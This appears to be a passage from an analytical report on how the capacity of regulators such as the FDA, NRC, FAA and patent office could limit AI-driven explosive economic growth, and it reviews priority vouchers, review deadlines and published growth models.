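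Priority also helps for a while when applications outgrow capacity. In the earlier example, applications grow by 50 percent a year and exceed capacity after half a year. Priority applications alone would take five years to reach capacity if they were a fifth of the total, and two and a half years if they were half. Once they exceeded capacity, they would take up all the reviewers' time and still have to queue, while ordinary applications would get no decisions.

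### Faster routes for drugs

The FDA offers drug companies several faster routes to approval. Priority review sets a goal of reviewing an application in six months instead of ten. Breakthrough designation gives a company more advice from the FDA during development if early clinical results suggest a large improvement over existing treatments. Fast track designation offers similar help for drugs that might meet an unmet need. Accelerated approval lets a company rely on an early measure, such as tumour shrinkage, that predicts a benefit to patients.

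Of these routes, accelerated approval most directly shortens the required tests. Priority review changes when staff do the work. Breakthrough advice may prevent a badly designed trial, but it takes up reviewers' time.

These routes are now common. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, which covers 1980 to 2022, found that over half of products had at least one special designation or used an expedited route. More than a quarter of new drugs approved since 1997 had fast track designation, and more than a fifth of those approved since 2012 had breakthrough designation. These shares can't be added together because one drug can have several designations. The figure of over half also includes orphan designation, which mainly gives financial incentives to develop drugs for rare diseases, so it overstates how many drugs moved ahead of others.

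Under the queueing model, giving half of all drugs priority should make the rest wait almost twice as long. The FDA prevents this as long as it meets its ten-month goal for ordinary drugs. Priority may then reduce something else, such as the advice other companies get or the time spent on each review.

### Vouchers that companies can sell

Congress has also made priority tradable. A company that wins approval for certain treatments, including some for tropical diseases and rare childhood diseases, can receive a priority review voucher. The company can use the voucher to get a six-month review of a later drug that would not otherwise qualify, or sell the voucher to another company.

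AbbVie paid $350 million for a voucher in 2015. Abeona Therapeutics sold one for $155 million in May 2025, and Bavarian Nordic sold one for $160 million the following month. A buyer who pays $155 million to shorten a review by four months must expect each month saved to be worth at least $39 million.

That is a good measure of what an early decision is worth to a company, but not of its worth to patients. The vouchers are meant to reward research on neglected diseases, so a badly ordered queue may be an acceptable drawback, but it is still a drawback. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI, 2026), a consumer group, cites a 2016 GAO report in which FDA officials complained that vouchers for childhood diseases interfered with their ability to set priorities by public health need.

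### The Commissioner's National Priority Voucher

In June 2025 the FDA announced a much faster route, with a target of one to two months. According to the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, a product can qualify by serving any of five national priorities, which include affordability, domestic manufacturing and unmet medical needs. Companies can't sell these vouchers. Voucher holders can submit an application in parts, and a panel of senior officials discusses the reviewers' findings.

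The table shows how long the first seven approvals took. The times from filing come from FDA announcements, and CSPI counted the days from the announcement of each voucher.

| Product | Use | Days from filing to approval | Days from voucher to approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentin XR | Bacterial infections | 60 | 54 |
| Hernexeos | Lung cancer | 44 | 112 |
| Tecvayli with daratumumab | Multiple myeloma | 55 | 80 |
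| Wegovy, higher dose | Obesity | 54 | 133 |
| Foundayo | Obesity | 50 | 146 |
| Otarmeni | Genetic hearing loss | 61 | 189 |
| Bizengri | Bile duct cancer | 42 | 3 |

The median time from filing was 54 days, so the FDA met its target for these products. But the programme also has a period of about 60 days before filing in which reviewers and the company deal with problems, so some of the work has moved outside the measured time.

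The first products were also unusually easy to review. Augmentin XR is an antibiotic that the FDA first approved in 2002, and the new decision seems to have been mainly about its manufacture. Perrone (2026), in *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns*, reports that FDA staff chose some early candidates because they could vet them quickly. By CSPI's count, at least nine of the 22 products with vouchers were already in another expedited or special programme. Bizengri was one of them, and since the FDA announced its voucher only three days before approving it, most of the review must have happened before the announcement.

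Harder cases took longer. Reuters reported in January 2026 that the FDA had postponed two voucher decisions after its scientists raised concerns, including one about the death of a patient taking one of the drugs. The other drug was bitopertin, for a rare blood disorder. The FDA rejected it after four months, twice as long as promised, according to BioSpace's *Disc’s FDA Rejection Raises Questions About Commissioner’s Vouchers*.

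McGovern (2026) reports in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* that the FDA had approved 12 of the 22 products by 12 November 2026, some at least eight months sooner than usual. Nine were still waiting. The agency had awarded no new vouchers since Makary left in May, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the programme. The health department denied that report and said the pilot was continuing. The two most recent approvals had not gone through the senior panel, and one took about as long as those of other breakthrough cancer drugs, so the voucher does not explain the speed of every approval on the list.

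Nobody seems to have measured how much the programme delayed other drugs, but it clearly demanded a lot of staff time. Perrone reports that the FDA first planned no more than five vouchers and had awarded 18 by January, while its drug centre had lost a fifth of its staff in a year. CSPI cites a news report that the FDA's dermatology division had to work only on bitopertin and still asked for more time. Woodcock, the former head of the drug centre, said the programme "probably penalizes all other applications", according to Bloomberg Law's *Former FDA Drug Chief Warns About Focus on Speed in Voucher Plan*. Her informed opinion matches what the queueing model would predict for a programme that adds no reviewers.

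The selection of products was also a problem. CSPI counted ten of the 22 as belonging to companies that made drug-pricing deals with the White House, and it could find no stated reason for 13 of the awards. Lower prices may benefit patients a great deal, so a price deal isn't necessarily a bad reason for priority. But priority raises the value of what a regulator approves only if the ranking reflects the products' value, and outsiders can't check a ranking without knowing the reasons for it.

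### Priority for patents and aircraft

The US patent office sells priority through its Track One programme. In 2025, a large company could pay about $4,500 to have the office aim for a final decision within a year. The office raised its annual cap on these requests from 15,000 to 20,000 that year.

The cap affects other applicants more than the price does. The cap of 20,000 is about 3 percent of the applications the office expects in 2027. If those applicants got a first response 15 months sooner and the number of examiners stayed the same, the others would wait about two weeks longer on average. If half of all applicants bought the same advantage, the others would wait 15 months longer.

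The FAA decides which certification projects go first without selling places in the queue. It used to hold new projects in a queue until staff were free, which it called sequencing. In 2014 it switched to starting projects promptly and using their priority to decide how soon specialists respond. A manufacturer can then begin work that doesn't need the FAA, which may save time even if the specialists are just as busy. But a low-priority project may still wait at every later step. A manufacturer that has already hired engineers and built prototypes loses more money from each month of waiting than one that hasn't started.

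### An 18-month limit for reactors

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power. One gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its licensing rules, and told it to decide future applications for new reactors within 18 months. The order enforces the limit on reviews by capping the hourly fees that the NRC can recover from an applicant. This may be a weak penalty, because other licence holders or taxpayers would probably pay any review costs above the cap.

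By late October 2026, a month before the rewrite was due, the NRC had finalised only one major change to its reactor rules under the order. But its reviews have become faster. X-energy applied in March 2025 and waited about 19 months for its permit at the Dow site, compared with about 24 months for Kemmerer and 29 for NuScale's second design.

These figures are not strong evidence that the order worked. TerraPower and X-energy both applied before Trump signed it, and their permits cover only construction. Kemmerer meets the 18-month limit only if the time is counted from when the NRC accepted the application to when it finished its safety review.

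Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC from 2012 to 2014, thinks the limit addresses the wrong problem. In the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *How the Trump Administration Is Reshaping Nuclear Oversight*, she argues that slow reviews are mostly the fault of applicants who file poor applications and answer questions badly. She says the NRC reviewed a naval reactor in 18 months and Kairos Power's demonstration reactor in about two years because both applicants answered its questions quickly and well. It spent a few years on an application from the start-up Oklo before rejecting it. She adds that the orders call for fewer NRC staff.

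Macfarlane has an obvious reason to defend the agency she led, and applicants aren't responsible for all the time a review takes. But her examples suggest that a strict deadline would help good applicants little, since the NRC can already decide their cases in about that time. For the others, the NRC would have to refuse the application early, reject it when time ran out, or approve it with questions still open. Early refusal would free reviewers for better applications, but approval with open questions would reduce safety.

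The choice becomes harder as the number of applications grows. By year 6 of the earlier example, companies file 1,139 applications and the regulator has time for 161 full reviews. To decide every application within a year, it could spend only 14 percent of the usual hours on each.

### Are drugs approved just before a deadline less safe?

The best evidence on hurried decisions comes from the FDA, which had no binding deadlines for drug reviews before the 1992 fee law. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. He counted how many later left the market or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind.

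His first results, published in 2008, showed such problems for 14 percent of the near-deadline drugs and 3 percent of the others. The FDA said it could not reproduce the numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. A senior official added that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline.

Carpenter then corrected the data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that he admitted missing four or five black box warnings but said some were missing from the FDA's records too. In the corrected data, which cover 1993 to 2005, 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved shortly before their deadlines had severe problems, compared with 5 percent of the 226 others.

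That is about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. With so few cases, four or five missed warnings matter. A simple 95 percent confidence interval for the difference of 10 percentage points runs from about 2 to 18, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The two sides also disagreed about how common near-deadline approvals were. Only 28 percent of the drugs in Carpenter's revised data count as near-deadline approvals, which is hard to reconcile with the FDA official's "vast majority" unless the two sides defined the period differently.

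Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, used more years of data and a wider range of safety problems. They found that approvals piled up just before the deadlines, and that drugs approved then had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Their evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggests that review suffers most in its last stage, when officials settle the label's wording and how to manage known risks. The reason they offer is that a missed deadline is obvious at once and Congress may punish it, whereas a bad decision may take years to be discovered.

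The main difficulty is that drugs approved near a deadline aren't a random sample. A drug with worrying data takes longer to review, so it is more likely to be undecided when the deadline approaches. It is also more likely to cause problems later, even without a deadline. Carpenter and colleagues matched similar drugs to reduce this bias, but matching can only account for differences that researchers can measure.

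Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli made this objection in a published reply, *Time Enough for Safety*. They argue that the 2012 paper leaves out obvious differences between the drugs and contains clear data errors, and they reran the analysis with their own corrected data. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so he had a stake in the answer, but he also knew the agency's records well.

The pile-up of decisions before deadlines is good evidence that deadlines change when the FDA decides. The evidence that deadlines make those decisions worse is suggestive but weaker. Even if haste caused the whole difference, it would amount to about nine drugs with severe problems in 13 years, which has to be weighed against patients getting many other drugs sooner. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that deadlines could do more good than harm.

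### Which measures add capacity?

| Measure | Total review work | Staff | Order of the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority review | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changes |
| Breakthrough designation | More advice, possibly fewer failed trials | Unchanged | Often changes |
| Accelerated approval | Shorter trials, with little direct effect on review hours | Unchanged | Often changes |
| Tradable vouchers | Unchanged | Unchanged, apart from a fee for using one | Changes |
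| National Priority Voucher | Moves some work before filing | Unchanged | Changes |
| Patent office's paid fast track | Unchanged | More, if the office spends the fees on examiners | Changes |
| FAA project ordering | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changes |
| Deadlines | Less only if reviewers check less or applications improve | More only if the legislature pays for it | May change, as reviewers turn to the cases due soonest |

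Selling priority places has the greatest unused potential to add staff. Abeona sold one voucher for $155 million, which would pay for about 650 FDA drug-review employees for a year at their average cost in 2025. That money now goes to the company that sells the voucher. To use it for more staff, the FDA would first have to get better at filling the posts it can already afford.

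## How have arguments about explosive growth treated regulation?

Most of the debate about regulation and explosive growth concerns whether governments could stop or restrict AI. Much less of it concerns how fast regulators could approve the reactors, aircraft and drugs that AI would help to produce, and none of the regulatory arguments described here quantifies approval capacity. Those who expect explosive growth make a good case that governments could not hold it off for ever. Their case that regulation would only postpone it is weaker, because it depends on whether each round of growth requires new approvals.

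### Where regulation could enter the growth loop

Davidson's full report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), starts from 10,000 years of history. For most of that time, a richer society ended up with more labour, capital and technology, so growth sped up until richer families began to have fewer children. AI that could replace workers would again let a richer society add more labour. Approval matters here if firms need it to turn their output into more AI workers, power stations or factories.

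MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, emphasize research more. They calculate that to fit a century of technological progress into a decade, total research effort would have to roughly double every year. They expect AI to exceed this rate easily, and automated industry to follow. They accept that human drug trials are hard to speed up, but argue that overall progress depends on the average across fields, not on the slowest field.

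Regulated products can lag far behind even when average growth is fast. If technology advanced ten times as fast as it does now, it would make fifty years of progress at today's rate during a five-year approval. By the time a regulator approved a new scanner, engineers could have designed a much better one.

In Forethought's note on the industrial explosion, Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe a stage before robot factories in which AI directs human workers. They estimate that better organisation, more productive workers and a shift of people into manual jobs could raise physical output about tenfold. They treat regulation as one of several human factors that affect how quickly firms adopt this way of working, so in their account it delays the start of the robot loop by an unspecified length of time.

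Binder also treats slow adoption as a delay and expects regulation to slow deployment. According to Forethought's summary of an interview with Binder, output could still double roughly every year under heavy regulation. That claim is plausible for the cost of regulation, because Binder's estimate uses American data from 2017 and so already includes what firms spent complying with that year's rules. But the estimate doesn't support the claim for waiting time, which has to be added to the growth calculation separately.

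### Restrictions on AI itself

Erdil and Besiroglu consider three ways in which regulation could slow AI's economic effects. Governments could restrict large training runs, the computations that produce an AI model. They could bar AI from doing certain work without human supervision, such as work in courtrooms or hospitals. Or they could use intellectual property law to keep developers from training AI on certain data.

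Erdil and Besiroglu think controls on AI are unlikely to block explosive growth. Large training runs need so much hardware that governments could police them for a while, but better algorithms and cheaper chips keep reducing what developers need. In the debate with Clancy, Besiroglu said training costs fall by about 60 percent a year. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost about $10,000 ten years later, and enforcing a limit would require surveillance on an unprecedented scale. Countries would also want AI for its military advantages. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore expect controls on AI to resemble the regulation of nuclear energy less than nuclear arms control, which has not stopped weapons from spreading.

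This argument is reasonable for AI training but applies poorly to product approval, where nuclear energy is the better comparison. A hobbyist might one day train a powerful model in secret, but nobody can secretly run a commercial nuclear power station or sell tickets for an uncertified airliner. Even if controls on AI are as easy to evade as Erdil and Besiroglu expect, an AI-designed reactor will still need an NRC licence.

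The ban on certain uses of AI is closer to the problem of approval. If the law requires an official to sign every decision, people must keep doing that task however capable AI becomes. Erdil and Besiroglu call this an artificial bottleneck, and its effect depends on how essential the task is.

### Many small bottlenecks

In 2023 Clancy put the chance of explosive growth at 10 to 20 percent, assuming AI that could do most human work, and Besiroglu put it at 65 percent. Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks", none of them decisive alone. Some would come from materials, data or the time crops take to grow, and others from regulation. Drugs need clinical trials, autonomous aircraft need clearance from the FAA, buildings need planning permission, and many professions need licences. Clancy thought governments would eventually adapt these rules to advanced AI, but slowly, because most changes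 would have to go through democratic politics.

Besiroglu replied that regulation might well keep growth near its historical rate, but that nobody could be confident that it would. Regulation had arguably slowed nuclear energy and human genetic modification, but AI could be worth far more than either, so the pressure to remove or bypass the rules would be much greater.

The weight a long list of obstacles deserves depends on how the obstacles are related. If ten independent obstacles each had a 10 percent chance of blocking explosive growth, the chance that at least one would block it would be 65 percent. If they all depended on the same underlying fact, that chance could be close to 10 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu make this point about several objections they review, which all depend on how well automated work can substitute for the remaining work. But Clancy's argument can hold even if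 no single obstacle stops the whole economy, because each could slow a different sector.

Binder replies that most sectors don't matter to the growth of physical production. Automated industry needs construction, machining and assembly, but it can grow whether or not AI replaces doctors, lawyers or babysitters. The next table applies this reasoning to Clancy's regulatory examples.

| Clancy's example | Does building more factories depend on it? | Likely effect of a fixed delay |
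|---|---|---|
| Selling cars through dealers | Hardly | Level effect at most |
| Planning permission and environmental assessment | Yes, for factories, mines and power stations | Growth effect, unless firms can apply well ahead |
| Clinical trials | No | Patients get each drug later |
| FAA clearance for autonomous aircraft | Partly, through freight | Small once firms can copy an approved design |
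| Professional licences | Partly, for engineers and architects | Some tasks stay with people |

Only planning and environmental approval is clearly inside the loop, and it often applies to each site separately. Clancy's list therefore supports the claim that people would wait a long time for new drugs more strongly than the claim that factories would stop multiplying. But delaying a single essential input can slow growth a lot, as the earlier example of a delay on a tenth of an industry's capital showed.

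Clancy and Binder also measure different things, so both could be right about the same economy. Clancy expects sectors with few bottlenecks to become so cheap that they make up little of GDP, while Binder counts physical output and does not convert it into GDP. Suppose the output of unregulated goods doubles every year and everything else grows at 2 percent. If people spend half their money on the unregulated goods, measured growth is about 0.36 a year. If falling prices reduce that share to a tenth, measured growth is about 0.09, even though the output of those goods still doubles every year.

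### Essential tasks that stay slow

Some economists think a few slow tasks can hold back everything else. Clancy describes a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which inventors have to complete every task on a long list. If machines take over half the tasks and the displaced workers retrain for the other half, innovation takes half as long. If each year machines take over 1 percent of tasks and innovation gets 1 percent harder, the effects cancel out and growth stays at 2 percent. Growth explodes only if automation becomes much faster or covers every task.

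Clancy argues that this fits the twentieth century, when machines took over a lot of work and growth did not accelerate. Besiroglu replies that earlier machines each automated a small part of production and required expensive changes around it, whereas AI could take over many tasks at once. AI has become much more capable since their debate, and Binder reports that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. That supports Besiroglu's view of how quickly tasks can be automated, but it isn't evidence that the remaining tasks will speed up.

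Product approval could easily be among the tasks that AI leaves to people. Besiroglu argues that output could rise tenfold or a hundredfold even if AI could do only three-quarters of all tasks. Binder similarly argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 could move to the remaining one.

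Erdil and Besiroglu give a formula for this. Let f be the share of tasks that people must still do, and σ the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is low when one task can't replace another. If AI does the other tasks in unlimited amounts, and everyone it displaces moves to the remaining ones, output is multiplied by

(1/f)^(1/(1 − σ))

Reassigning the workers matters a great deal. If nobody can move, the same production function gives a multiple of only (1/f)^(σ/(1 − σ)).

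| Share of tasks left to people | Elasticity of substitution | Rise in output if displaced workers move | Rise in output if nobody moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1/2 | 100 times | 10 times |
| 25 percent | 1/2 | 16 times | 4 times |
| 10 percent | 1/3 | 32 times | 3 times |
| 25 percent | 1/3 | 8 times | 2 times |

An eightfold rise would still average 30 percent a year if it took eight years, but a twofold rise would have to happen in less than three years to reach that average.

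The replies from Besiroglu and Binder depend on the column in which workers move. Assuming that workers move is reasonable for building work or warehouse jobs, but less so for regulatory review. A displaced accountant can't learn to judge reactor safety cases within a month, and experienced reviewers can train only so many newcomers at once. For the first few years of a surge, the column in which nobody moves is probably the better guide to approvals.

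### Can institutions keep up?

Sam Hammond, whose warning about overloaded agencies came up earlier, responded to Davidson and to Erdil and Besiroglu in *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023). The essay is mostly about economics. Hammond expects diminishing returns to extra AI workers, and quotes Charles Jones's view that growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". He thinks AI would speed up growth for a while, perhaps dramatically, but doubts it could sustain a rate of 30 percent a year.

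Hammond argues that anyone who expects growth to break through existing rules is implicitly forecasting "massive property rights violations and a broader institutional regime change", because present institutions could not handle that much economic activity. Of these authors, Hammond comes closest to describing a capacity limit, but gives no figure for how much activity institutions can handle or how fast that capacity could grow.

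Erdil and Besiroglu pointed to China, which sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and peaked at about 15 percent. They argue that explosive growth would need only twice that peak rate, with AI to help. Hammond objects that China started from a much lower base. A country that is catching up can also copy technologies that others have already tested. China's record is therefore good evidence of how fast people can build, but not of how fast regulators can judge new designs.

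Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that building useful products is slower than improving AI methods, and that adopting those products is slower still, because there is a limit to how fast people, organisations and institutions can change. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. In their account, regulation is one of several influences that spread AI's effects over decades. It therefore lowers the growth rate for a long time, even if nobody tries to stop AI.

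Binder responds to such arguments by saying that AI workers would spread more like newly arrived skilled workers than like cars or railways, because firms could give them existing jobs. People have already adopted generative AI faster than they adopted the personal computer or the internet. This is a good answer for office work and software, but an aircraft company that hires a thousand AI engineers still has to wait for its type certificate.

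### Does any of the models include review capacity?

The most detailed model, *GATE* (Epoch AI, 2025), simulates how investment in computing power automates tasks and raises output. Users can imitate regulation by capping the size of training runs or taxing hardware. Epoch AI mentions that rules keeping AI out of certain occupations, such as judge and lawyer, could be added later.

*GATE* tracks seven quantities over time: labour, physical capital, computing hardware, the largest training run, hardware efficiency, software efficiency, and total effective computing power. To represent a queue for approval, it would also have to track the backlog and include a rule for how many applications regulators decide. In the model, new physical capital also enters service without an approval delay.

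What the model does have is an *adjustment cost*, which makes capital more expensive the faster firms try to add it. If K is existing capital and x is the amount firms add in a year, the cost is

x + ax²/(2K)

where a is measured in years. This slows growth, but in a different way from an approval delay, because firms can overcome it by spending more. Suppose a is five years, firms reinvest everything and nothing wears out. An economy that would otherwise double every year then grows at 0.36. If its capital became ten times as productive, growth would rise to 1.47. With a fixed five-year approval delay, it would reach only 0.52, as calculated earlier. A user of *GATE* therefore can't reproduce an approval delay just by choosing a higher adjustment cost.

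The table compares the arguments made since 2023.

| Argument | What drives growth | Regulation considered | How it enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | AI workers who produce more AI workers and new ideas | Limits on training, data and uses of AI | Mainly a political obstacle outside the growth models |
| Forethought | Robot factories that build robot factories | Rules affecting AI-directed work | Delay |
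| MacAskill and Moorhouse | AI research, then automated industry | Drug trials, environmental rules, tests of AI before release | Delay in slow fields, lower growth in stricter countries |
| Binder | Automated industry that reinvests its output | Restrictions or bans on robots | Delay; a ban is a political obstacle outside the model |
| *GATE* | Computing power that automates tasks | Caps on training runs, taxes on hardware | Slower automation and growth |
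| Clancy | Innovation that needs every task done | Drug trials, aviation clearance, permits, licences | Lower growth rate, described in words |
| Hammond | Technology and institutions | Existing institutions in general | Political obstacle, with a capacity limit implied |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Gradual adoption of AI | Safety rules, among other influences | Lower growth rate for decades |

In Erdil and Besiroglu's separate model of investment delays, discussed earlier, the lag stays the same however many projects firms start. The model can therefore represent a slow regulator, but not one that takes longer when it has more projects to review.

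### Do large profits lead to deregulation?

Erdil and Besiroglu expect the potential gains from AI to create powerful incentives to remove restrictions or get around them. Clancy objects that this argument assumes part of its conclusion, because AI has to become very powerful before the gains are large enough to get the law changed. If other bottlenecks hold AI back, the incentives may never become strong enough.

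Timing poses a similar problem. The 787 and Kemmerer examples showed that removing approval time increases growth far more once the other work is fast. Reform therefore helps most at that point, so a slow legislature also does the most harm then.

Even late reform could mean that approval delays lower the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. Suppose an industry could double every year but grows at a rate of only 0.22 a year because every new machine waits five years for approval. If the legislature abolishes the wait after seven years, the industry then grows at full speed but stays about five years behind where it would have been. The lag is about three years if all the finished machines in the queue can start work at once. The argument from profit therefore requires only that reform comes eventually, even if it comes late.

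Large profits don't always lead to reform, however. A company with an approved design gains when its rivals have to wait. Boeing had much to gain from light oversight, but Congress tightened the rules after the 737 MAX crashes. Profits could also pay for more reviewers without weakening any standard, although the FDA's unfilled posts show that money alone may not be enough.

Besiroglu suggests that deregulation could also happen if AI made most human labour worthless and helped governments suppress protest. Those who profited from growth could then shape the rules with little regard for everyone else. This too depends on AI being extremely powerful before deregulation happened.

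### Can one permissive country raise world growth?

Binder argues that a ban would be very hard to sustain because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere. If the United States refused to build one and China did not, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Even if both refused, they would have to stop every other country from acquiring the robots and the AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that authoritarian countries might grow faster partly because they are more willing to ignore environmental rules, and that more careful countries might lower their standards to keep up.

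The arithmetic supports Binder. Suppose a country with 1 percent of world output starts to double its output every year while the rest of the world grows at 3 percent. After about six years, world growth passes 30 percent a year and the country produces about a third of world output. A country that starts with 0.1 percent would take about nine and a half years. Binder expects the first doubling of overall production to take several years, which would lengthen these times, but even a very small country could eventually matter.

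The calculation assumes that the country can build or import everything its factories need. If it depended on foreign chips, for example, the countries that made them could limit its growth. The country would also need enough energy and raw materials, which Binder thinks many countries have.

A permissive country can license its own power stations and factories as quickly as it likes, and these approvals are the most likely to be inside the growth loop. But it cannot approve an airliner or a drug for sale elsewhere. Companies often apply first to the FDA because they want to sell in America, and a quick approval from a small country wouldn't let them do that. World output could therefore grow explosively while patients in stricter countries still waited years for new drugs.

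Binder's comparison with American states has a similar limit. If one state bans robots, factories can move to another. But the FAA, the NRC and the FDA apply federal law in every state, so a company can't avoid their queues by moving from California to Nevada.

### What England's ban on machinery exports shows

Erdil and Besiroglu found few past technologies that raised output as much as AI might, so they looked to the Industrial Revolution. England banned the export of some machinery and the emigration of skilled workers to keep its lead. Drawing on a 1977 history by David Jeremy, they report that people smuggled machines, blueprints and workers out of the country from the 1780s to the 1840s. By the 1840s the policies seemed futile, and the government repealed them. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that England did not meaningfully slow the spread of its technology.

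Smuggling shows that people evaded the ban, but not how much faster the technology would have spread without it. The ban could have delayed foreign manufacturers by several years and still looked futile by the end. To measure its effect, a historian would need to compare machines covered by the ban with similar ones that manufacturers could export freely.

The example is most relevant to controls on AI models, which people can copy much more easily than a spinning machine. It also supports Binder's argument about permissive countries, because the smuggled machines were useful in places that welcomed them, and a foreign manufacturer needed only one to start making copies.

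Product approval differs from an export ban because the product is useful only if people can use it openly, so the regulator doesn't have to find a hidden machine. An airline that obtained an uncertified aircraft would still need permission to carry passengers, and having one wouldn't help another airline get permission. Evasion is easier where customers can buy directly and the product is hard to trace, or where a new service grows too popular to ban, as Uber did. It is much harder for reactors and airliners. The failure of the export ban is therefore weak evidence that companies would get round product approval.

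### Does past delay imply a permanent cap?

Clancy and Hammond both draw on the long record of steady growth in rich countries. Those countries had regulation, but they also had a limited supply of workers and research that was getting harder, so their record can't show what regulation would do if AI removed the other limits. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that they know of no compelling evidence that regulation could have done more than delay earlier revolutions in production. But there are so few comparable cases that the lack of such evidence is not a strong reason to think it couldn't have.

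Regulators' past capacity is also a poor guide to any permanent limit. Regulators responded late to the surges in generic drugs and drones, but those cases do not show the most that they could do.

But even a temporary cap could prevent explosive growth if it lasted long enough. If full automation would eventually make the economy 100 times larger, and regulation spread that rise over more than 18 years at a constant growth rate, growth would stay below 30 percent a year. For a 10,000-fold rise, the cap would have to last about 35 years. Erdil and Besiroglu think governments are unlikely to keep AI restrictions in force for several decades. This is a more cautious claim than saying that regulation can cause only a short delay.

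However, growth might not be spread evenly over time. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula with an elasticity of 1/2, automating the first tenth of all tasks raises output by only 23 percent, while reducing the share of tasks left to people from 20 percent to 10 percent quadruples it. If governments barred AI from the last few essential tasks for decades and then suddenly lifted the restrictions, growth could still be explosive at that point. A queue for factory approvals would hold growth back more steadily, until the regulator sped up or the legislature changed what needs approval.
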